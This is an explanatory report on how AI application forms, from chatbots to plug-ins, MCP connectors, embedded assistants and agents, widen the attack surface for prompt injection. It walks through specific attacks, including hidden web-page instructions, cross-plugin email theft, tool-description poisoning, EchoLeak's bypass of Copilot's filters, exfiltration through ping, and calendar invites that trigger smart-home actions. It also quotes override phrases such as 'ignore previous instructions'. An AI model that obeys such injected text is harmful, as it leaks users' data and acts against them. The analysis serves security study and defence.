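# Security risks from rapidly changing AI application forms, and why regulation and assurance lag behind them

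## AI application forms and how each sets the attack surface

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding tool Claude Code all run on such models but connect them to very different things. An application form is the way a developer puts a model to use: as a chatbot, a host for third-party add-ons, an assistant inside an email program, or an agent that works through a task largely by itself. The attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence the system or take something from it. It depends largely on the application form, so two products that run the same model can have quite different attack surfaces.

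The security of AI products is hard to judge because their form keeps changing. Testers, standards bodies and legislators describe the systems that exist at the time, and at least one new form has appeared every year since 2022. A list of chatbot risks can be accurate about the model and still omit most of what can go wrong once that model can read and answer email from strangers.

### What goes in and what comes out

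A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application assembles a sequence of tokens, usually starting with the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and then the user's request. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer ends. On its own, a model only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it.

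Developers have added retrieval, tools, memory and permissions to this arrangement. With retrieval, the software fetches search results, web pages or documents and adds their text to the sequence, so people other than the user now write part of the input. A tool is a function the model can call, such as sending an email or running a command. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and adds the result to the sequence. Memory keeps text from one session and inserts it into later ones. Permissions determine which files and accounts the tools can open and whose identity they use.

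Small errors do more harm in an assistant connected to other systems than in a plain chatbot, where they would only produce incorrect text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an assistant that is connected to a customer database and asked to update one customer's contact details. If the assistant has broad permissions, a careless or hostile prompt could lead it to change the wrong record or export more data than intended.

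The main forms arrived in roughly this order:

- Chatbot, November 2022: OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a model for conversation; the weblog of the programmer Simon Willison carries an account that dates the launch to 30 November.
- Search chatbot, early 2023: Microsoft's Bing Chat answered from search results and, through a sidebar in the Edge browser, from the page the user had open.
- Plug-in host, March 2023: OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced support for plug-ins, third-party add-ons that give an AI application new tools or data.
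- Embedded assistant, 2023: Microsoft 365 Copilot put a model inside software people already used, working with the user's own data and permissions.
- Agent that operates a computer, October 2024: Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) opened this ability to the public as a beta.
- Connectors on a common standard, November 2024: Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) released MCP, an open standard for links between a model and outside services.
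- Browser agent, 2025: OpenAI released a browser automation feature, ChatGPT agent, in July and the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October, by the dates that Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, gives.
- General work agent, July 2026: OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, calls "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

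Older forms are still in use, and one product often combines several. The boundaries between forms are also loose. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that "agent" has no settled definition and provisionally defines it as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. A chatbot with a single plug-in could meet that definition. Here, "agent" means a model-based system that plans and takes several actions toward a goal with little human approval, a narrower sense that is more useful for security.

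### Prompt injection and its cause

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published that September, two months before ChatGPT's release. He was commenting on an experiment by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and write "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did.

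Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A site that looks up a customer builds a command in the database language SQL, and if a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the name field, careless code will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never executes the name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they don't process instructions and data separately. Inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the recruiter's criteria.

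Developers try to mark which text is instruction and which is data. They put delimiters around outside material and add role labels that show whether text comes from the user or a tool. Some also train their models to give the user's text priority. The evidence so far is that these measures help but do not reliably keep instructions and data apart. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating them. Neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning did this reliably while keeping the model useful. Those models are old now, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

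Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for the reason prompt injection works. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the label's effect on those activations. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed, and found that text written like a user's request registered internally as user text even under a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants) rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

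In the same experiments, ordinary injections hidden in a web page succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts against most of the models. But when Ye and colleagues disguised the same command better, it worked more than half the time. They take this as a sign that training teaches models to recognise familiar attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. If so, a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises against the particular system or defence.

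Could a better model close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, claim a proof that it could not. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Suppose an observer sees one such vector and has to guess which kind of text it came from, both being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

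$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the best guesser is still wrong once in a hundred times. The error reaches zero only without any overlap, and at the input there is always overlap, because a word like "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues add two further steps. The model's attention mechanism mixes untrusted text into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding a message.

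The argument proves less than its headline claims. Deeper in the network, each vector also reflects its context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. Their security property also concerns re-encodings that preserve a message's meaning, which is an awkward fit for a plain-English order on a web page. And a proof that perfect security is impossible doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. It is still useful to know that the result does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other institutions, starts from a similar diagnosis, a single stream of tokens with no separation at the source, and concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component.

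Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and talks a model out of its own rules, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. In the more serious kind of injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

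### Indirect injection

An injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker then needs no access to the victim's application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of such attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a chat application around two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4, and gave it tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. They also tested two live products, Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they put instructions in a web page's invisible comments and opened the page with the Edge sidebar switched on.

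In one session, a researcher played a journalist and asked Bing Chat about the weather. Following a hidden prompt, Bing Chat began to chat about the user's work, obtained a name and then pressed the user to follow a link. The prompt had told it to persuade without raising suspicion but had suggested no tactics, so the model came up with its own. In a mock email program, an incoming message made the model look up the address book and forward the message to everyone in it, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another test, the model saved part of the injected prompt to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, which made the injected prompt take effect again.

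Safeguards can become outdated when an application gains new sources of input. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but the same sort of prompt went through when it came from a web page. Microsoft had evidently built the filter for a chatbot where the user is the main threat, so it did not protect one that also reads the web.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on models that are now obsolete and reported no success rates. Their Copilot attack became much less effective when they placed it inside a larger program. The work therefore showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would happen. Later reports filled in some of this. In June 2025 Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had shown data theft of this type, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server a few weeks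 before he wrote. He adds that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. Blocking that route did not make the model any less likely to follow the injected text.

### The confused deputy

A similar problem arose in computer security long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler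 overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's words, it "became wrong" when the company added the licence, even though nobody had changed that code.

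A model with tools is in the position of Hardy's compiler. It acts with the user's authority, but it also takes in text from people who have none. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only pass on a right that he had. The compiler's code could then specify whose authority it was using for each write. A language model has no equivalent line of code at which to attach the origin of an instruction, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises assuming that some confusion will remain and limiting the damage it can do.

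### Three questions about any application

If the weakness comes with the model, exposure depends on what the developer has built around it. Three questions cover most of this exposure: who can write to the application's input, what private data the application can reach, and what it can send or do. The answers below are for typical products of each form, though individual products vary.

| Form | Who can write to its input | Private data within reach | What it can send or do |
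|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, and the author of any text the user pastes in | Whatever the user types | Display an answer, including links |
| Plug-in host | Also the plug-in's maker and the sources it draws on | Accounts the user has linked | Whatever the plug-in's functions allow |
| Embedded assistant | Also anyone who can email the user or share a document | Mailbox, files, calendar | Draft or send messages, edit documents |
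| Agent | Also the author of any page, file or tool result it meets on the way | Files and credentials in its working environment | Run commands, browse, change other systems |

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an application has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the content it reads and make it send private data out. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that follows a hidden instruction in a message from an unknown sender, gathers sensitive mail and forwards it. The danger is lower if the agent handles mail only from trusted senders, sees only part of the inbox, or can write only to approved recipients. (The "Rule of Two", a later design rule, builds on the same idea.) Each restriction also removes something the user probably wanted.

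The third element, a way to send data out, is easy to underrate because ordinary features can provide it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which the app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversation included in the image's address. In a second case, Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, a routine command that checks whether another computer responds. The attackers sent out a stolen key by putting it in the name of the computer that `ping` looked up.

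The trifecta applies to data theft, and other attacks may not need all three of its conditions. Greshake and colleagues also made Bing Chat give false summaries of its search results, which required untrusted content and a trusting reader but no private data. A stranger's instruction can make an agent delete files without any outward channel. The third question above therefore covers what the application can do as well as what it can send.

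### Counting the paths

An AI assistant's exposure to attack can grow quickly even when the underlying model stays the same. A hypothetical assistant reads three untrusted sources (incoming email, web pages and shared documents) and can take four actions (send an email, create a calendar entry, edit a file and open a web address). An instruction planted in any source might trigger any action, so there are up to 3 × 4 = 12 attack paths. If the user connects the assistant to a service that tracks customer complaints, it gains one new source (the complaints, which anyone can submit) and one new action (posting a reply). This raises the maximum to 4 × 5 = 20 attack paths.

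Of the eight new paths, three lead from the old sources to the new action, four lead from the new source to the old actions, and one runs from the connector back to itself, from a complaint to a posted reply. A reviewer who examined the connector by itself would therefore see only the last of these. The figures are upper limits, since good design will close some paths and others are harmless. They also don't account for attacks that may chain several actions together or wait in memory for a later session.

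### Assurance and regulation

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is secure or safe enough for a stated use. It relies on evidence from tests, audits and incident records. Assessors often plan the work from a risk taxonomy, a published classification of risks. Examples include the lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks prompt injection first for language-model applications. Assessors may present the result as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

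Regulation is the set of binding rules that a public authority makes and can enforce. A law can require a company to obtain assurance, but a company may also obtain it because a customer or an insurer insists. A thoroughly tested product may still break the law, and one that meets every legal duty may have a new connector that nobody has tested.

Regulation and assurance both depend on describing the system they cover, regulation by legal category and assurance by version and configuration. A tester who examined the assistant in the example before the complaints connector was added can vouch for 12 paths, but the customer is now running 20. The Frontier Model Forum says that safeguards for agents will need "continuous reassessment", but it divides responsibility for them among model developers, deployers, tool providers, the outside services that agents interact with, and users. Each controls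 part of the attack surface, and a user who switches on a connector can enlarge it without the others knowing.

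## Plug-ins and tool connectors

In 2023, a ChatGPT user could enlarge the attack surface by choosing a plug-in from a store, and MCP connectors make this just as easy today. In both cases, a third party writes text that enters the model's input and runs software that the model can call.

### A plug-in call, step by step

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, describe how ChatGPT handled a plug-in, with the travel site Kayak as their example. Kayak supplied a manifest, a short file with one description for people browsing the store and another for the model. It also supplied a specification that listed the plug-in's functions, such as flight search, and the data each one needed. A call then ran as follows:

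1. The user enabled the plug-in, and ChatGPT added the model's description and the list of functions to the model's input.
2. The user asked for something, and the model judged from the descriptions whether it needed a plug-in and which one.
3. The model filled in the data, such as the departure city, and the platform sent the request to Kayak's server. Where a user had linked an account, a plug-in could act in that account with the user's authority.
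4. The server did the work and returned text, which the model read and turned into an answer.

A plug-in's description sits in the same stream of tokens as the user's words, so the model can treat it as an instruction. The description of AMZPRO, a plug-in for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plug-in without using it and wrote to ChatGPT in another language, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session. That instruction was harmless, but a hostile one would have applied just as widely, and the user might never have seen it.

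At the second step, the model chooses between plug-ins based on how their makers advertise them. Expedia's plug-in description said that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use Expedia for travel questions. When two rival travel plug-ins were also enabled, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which one the user preferred.

The third step lets the model select what data leaves the conversation. Iqbal and colleagues gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT passed all of these details to a plug-in called Magic. According to Magic's description, there was no need to ask for personal information, and ChatGPT did not ask for any because the conversation already contained it.

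The model may treat the result a plug-in returns as a new instruction. OpenAI banned plug-ins from putting instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, yet one called AI Agents returned a field named "instructions". A plug-in with an honest developer can also return instructions if it fetches web pages, because it passes on whatever the page's author wrote.

### The first attacks on ChatGPT plug-ins

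OpenAI announced plug-ins on 23 March 2023 and began releasing them to the public on 12 May, according to Losey (2023), in *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then published an attack through VoxScript, a plug-in that reads the transcripts of YouTube videos. He added a line to the transcript of one of his own videos and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT told a joke and called itself a Genie, as Tom's Hardware reported in *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. Losey was already trying to reproduce the attack on 18 May, so the first published attack came within eight weeks of the announcement and a week of the public release.

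His next demonstration stole private data. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, a 19 May post on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes how. The WebPilot plug-in fetched a web page containing an injection, which made ChatGPT call a second plug-in, Zapier, to read the user's latest Gmail message. ChatGPT then used WebPilot to open a web address that included the message's content, which sent that content to the attacker.

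Both plug-ins did what their makers had advertised. WebPilot brought in a stranger's text, Zapier had access to the mailbox, and the danger came from having both in one conversation. Rehberger calls this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He takes the name from an old attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser act on another, and he links the plug-in attack to the confused deputy. In another demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a web page made a user's private GitHub repositories public through the Chat With Code plug-in. OpenAI's rules required plug-ins to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, but Iqbal and colleagues conclude that it did not fully enforce its rules.

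For their own study, they downloaded the manifests of 268 plug-ins on 6 June 2023. They drew up a taxonomy of how users, plug-ins and the platform could attack one another, starting from known attacks on phones and the web. They revised it as they read each plug-in's files and installed the ones that looked capable of an attack. By their count, 37 plug-ins had the means to manipulate users, 35 to harvest users' data, 27 to take over their accounts on other services and 6 to take control of the ChatGPT session. One plug-in for managing servers asked users for their password or private key.

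These counts measure capability. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks and stress that many of the risks may come from bugs or careless design. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and the researchers answered that users and other plug-ins were at risk too. OpenAI may have been right about its own servers, but its reply did not address the risk to users, whose email could be sent to a stranger. OpenAI gave a similar answer about a way to leak data through images, which Rehberger had reported on 9 April 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, the company marked the issue "won't fix".

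OpenAI withdrew plug-ins in 2024. Their replacement, Actions, followed a similar structure inside customised versions of ChatGPT.

### MCP and poisoned tool descriptions

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the first version of the specification is dated 5 November. OpenAI had designed its plug-ins for its own product, whereas an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, can work with any application that supports the standard. Tool calls work much as they did with plug-ins. The application gets a list of tools and their descriptions from the server, the model picks one, and the server returns a result. Some servers run on the user's own computer with the user's access to files, while others are remote services.

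On 1 April 2025, less than five months after the date on that first specification, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described what appears to be the first published attack on MCP. In this attack, which the security company called tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user normally does not. Downes (2025), in a short commentary of the same title, notes that the demonstration extracted private keys and sent them to an attacker's email address. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the affected providers.

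As with AMZPRO, a poisoned tool can do harm without being called, because its description is in the model's input from the moment the user connects it. The descriptions from all connected servers share that input, so one server can change how the model uses another. For example, the description of a tool that tells jokes could include an instruction to copy every email to an extra address. The mail server would then receive a correctly formed request under the user's login.

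A server can also replace a tool's definition with a malicious one after the user has approved it, an attack known as a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, attributes this to the lack of a cryptographic check that the definition is still the one the user accepted. Applications at the time did not alert users when a definition changed. Invariant Labs released a scanner for both poisoned descriptions and rug pulls, announcing it in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) ten days after its first warning.

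Warning users about every tool change would probably teach them to click through the warnings, because most would concern routine maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%.

It is unclear how often attackers poison tool descriptions. An unsigned post on northecho-dev.pages.dev reports no confirmed case in 1,139 servers. Its scanner flagged seven, but two were security tools that contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" because they search for it. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, checked 33 servers and found that all eight prompt-injection alerts were false alarms. Both sources are weak, and a scan covers only the description on the day it runs. Still, the findings suggest that the attack, though demonstrated, may be rare in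 practice.

### Ordinary flaws in connector software

MCP servers also have bugs unrelated to hidden instructions. For example, a tool that saves files might take the file's location from the model. If the tool's code inserts that location into a system command without checking it, an attacker can craft a location that runs a second command. Security researchers have known about this flaw, called command injection, for decades. MCP adds a new way to exploit it, because an attacker may only need to influence the text that the model reads. OWASP's first list of risks for language-model applications covered such weaknesses under "Insecure Plugin Design".

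The flaw can also be on the user's side of the connection. CVE-2025-6514 (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) affected mcp-remote, a program that lets applications on a user's computer connect to remote servers. A hostile server could exploit the flaw to run commands on that computer. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026) rates the severity of a flaw in mcp-remote at 9.6 out of 10.

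Counts of MCP vulnerability records need care, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept only 24 after filtering, most of them critical or high in severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched a similar catalogue in the same month, February 2026, and kept 35 of 116 records. It also included security notices from GitHub, which brought its total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

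### How many public servers are vulnerable

The main 2026 measurements differ enormously because the studies looked for different things. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used security search engines to find live remote servers and checked how each controlled access. It also tested by hand some of the servers that used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application access to an account without handing over the password. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) ran active security tests against internet-facing servers in July 2026.

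*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced data through source code from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a system command. It then wrote ordinary-language prompts and revised them until a model-based agent triggered the suspected flaw. It counted only the flaws it could trigger.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Servers with no authentication | 3,233 (40.55%) |
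| Zhou and colleagues | 119 servers using OAuth | Servers with at least one authentication flaw | 119 (100%) |
| Padilla | 414 internet-facing servers | Reportable flaws in live tests | 68 flaws |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 open-source repositories | New flaws confirmed by a working attack | 106 flaws |

Although 40.55% of the servers required no authentication, many of these had nothing worth stealing. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. But one, meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

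The 100% figure is harder to generalise. The 119 servers were left from 2,428 after the team removed duplicates and servers it could not test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls. The excluded servers may well be better protected. Padilla's headline figure, that 91.8% of tested servers lacked OAuth, also sounds worse than it is, because a server without OAuth may still require a key, as 29% did in the larger sample.

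Sun and colleagues confirmed about one flaw per 376 repositories. This is a minimum, since they looked for only three kinds of flaw. Studies that inspect code or registry records without running an attack tend to report higher rates. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites one that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers and another that identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or 1.2%.

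Many automated alerts are also wrong. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, reports that Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, checked a sample of scanner alerts by hand and confirmed fewer than half. Afsar also tried 400 locally run servers, drawn at random from the official registry, once each, and only 48.8% started and answered correctly. Percentages based on all listed servers therefore count many that nobody can readily use.

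Weak access control is common among the remote servers that researchers could reach, but confirmed code flaws are much rarer, so this evidence does not support a single percentage of "vulnerable servers". The possible damage is growing, though. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which the share of usage going to tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

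### What the protocol's maintainers changed

The maintainers have concentrated on who may connect to a server. Zhou and colleagues trace the changes through the dated versions of the specification:

- 5 November 2024: no required authentication for remote servers.
- 26 March 2025: OAuth 2.1 became the required framework for authentication over the web.
- 18 June 2025: servers had to check that an access token was meant for them, which makes it harder to reuse a token issued for another service.
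- 25 November 2025: the specification preferred a new way for applications to identify themselves. It kept the older method, which lets any application register automatically, mainly for compatibility.

The last change addresses a weakness that is common in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found flaws connected with automatic registration in 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested. But changing the specification does not update servers already in use, and Padilla notes that a developer can still leave OAuth out altogether. The changes also do little about tool poisoning. A correctly authenticated server can still send a tool description with hidden instructions, and Sun and colleagues point out that the specification does not enforce a match between a tool's description and what its code does.

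### Store review and services that change

A phone app store can review an app as a fixed file. The review may miss something, but users install the same version that the reviewer examined, and the developer has to submit any update.

Each plug-in in ChatGPT's store ran on its developer's own server, so the developer could change the service behind an approved description at any time, although OpenAI said it would remove plug-ins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues report that a single reviewer handled every published plug-in. They found some that openly broke the rules, including one that charged users, which OpenAI prohibited. They recommended that platforms host the plug-ins' code themselves so that each update would go through review.

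For MCP, Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly a review of the official registry goes out of date. The study followed 19,099 servers over 89 days. On a typical day, 1.465% of registry entries changed in some way. If each change hit a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 36\%.$$

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same few servers kept changing: the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

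Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most often works badly for the descriptions that a registry scanner reads. Rechecking the top 5% would catch only about a fifth of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed in the next period, because most of them had no earlier description change. About half of all description changes were on servers too new to have a history. Bharti instead recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes, with regular sweeps of the whole registry. In the last month of the study, this would have meant about 39 rechecks a day, which an automated scanner could easily handle.

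These registry descriptions, however, are blurbs of up to 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. An application can also fingerprint the tool descriptions, which would catch a swapped one, by hashing the tool list each time it connects and asking for approval again if the list has changed. Fingerprinting would also work for the code of a server installed on the user's computer, as long as the user stays on the reviewed version.

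Neither fingerprint covers what a remote service does with a request or what text it returns. The service's operator can change both without changing any description. Skill stores for personal agents have a similar weakness when a skill relies on an outside service. By Afsar's count, remote-only servers rose from 42.6% of the official registry on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August. They also come and go quickly. Of the 464 live servers Padilla found in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

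## Assistants built into email, office software and browsers

Users add plug-ins and connectors one service at a time, but an assistant built into an email program, office suite or browser can access the data there from the start. United Nations University explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can draw on an organisation's emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations.

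Such an assistant has the same access as the user, which usually covers far more than the user ever looks at. An employee may have permission to open thousands of documents without knowing they exist, but an assistant can search them all to answer one question. Strangers can also add to what it reads, since anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation. The product therefore comes with two parts of Willison's trifecta, private data and untrusted content. The user may not have chosen any of this, because a software maker or an employer can switch the assistant on in an update.

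### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale to large businesses on 1 November 2023. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker steal data without the victim opening a link or an attachment. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search pulls the email into the model's input, along with internal files.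 The model then follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer, the same route as in the attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. The image loads automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

The attack crossed three protections:

- **Injection classifier:** Microsoft screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
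- **Link filter:** Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
- **Content security policy:** this browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

None of these protections stopped an outsider's email from entering the same input as confidential files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this mixing an "LLM Scope Violation". Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping the two strictly separate, but they accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. For example, an assistant has to read both a supplier's email and an internal contract to help an employee compare them.

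Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips those links and images from incoming external content. A company that had tested Copilot in April was therefore using a different system in June, although it had changed nothing itself.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind is debatable, since Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and Rehberger had reported a leak through images in ChatGPT two years earlier. EchoLeak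 matters more for how much company data Copilot could reach than for its novelty.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send inbox data to an attacker's address. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected the attack. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

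### The calendar-invitation study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In most of their experiments, they hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, including the instruction.

To stop one part of the assistant from taking over another, Google designed it so that only a central model can start the specialised agents that handle the calendar, smart-home devices and other tasks. But the calendar agent passes its results, including the hostile title, back to the central model. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thank you" and then call the smart-home agent. In the researchers' demonstrations, thanking the assistant switched on a boiler, opened the windows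 or started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video.

The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes: poisoning a single conversation, poisoning long-term memory, misusing the same agent's tools, calling another agent, and opening another app. Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by combining its impact and likelihood, using a method adapted from a car-security standard.

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
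|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper puts the share rated high or above at 73%, but the listed ratings give 10 of 14, or 71%.

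The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most scenarios got 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge needed, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction:

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5.$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt, and the study gives no success rates. The worm is also extrapolated from the email theft.

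Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google later said that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers for detecting prompt injection. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on live products.

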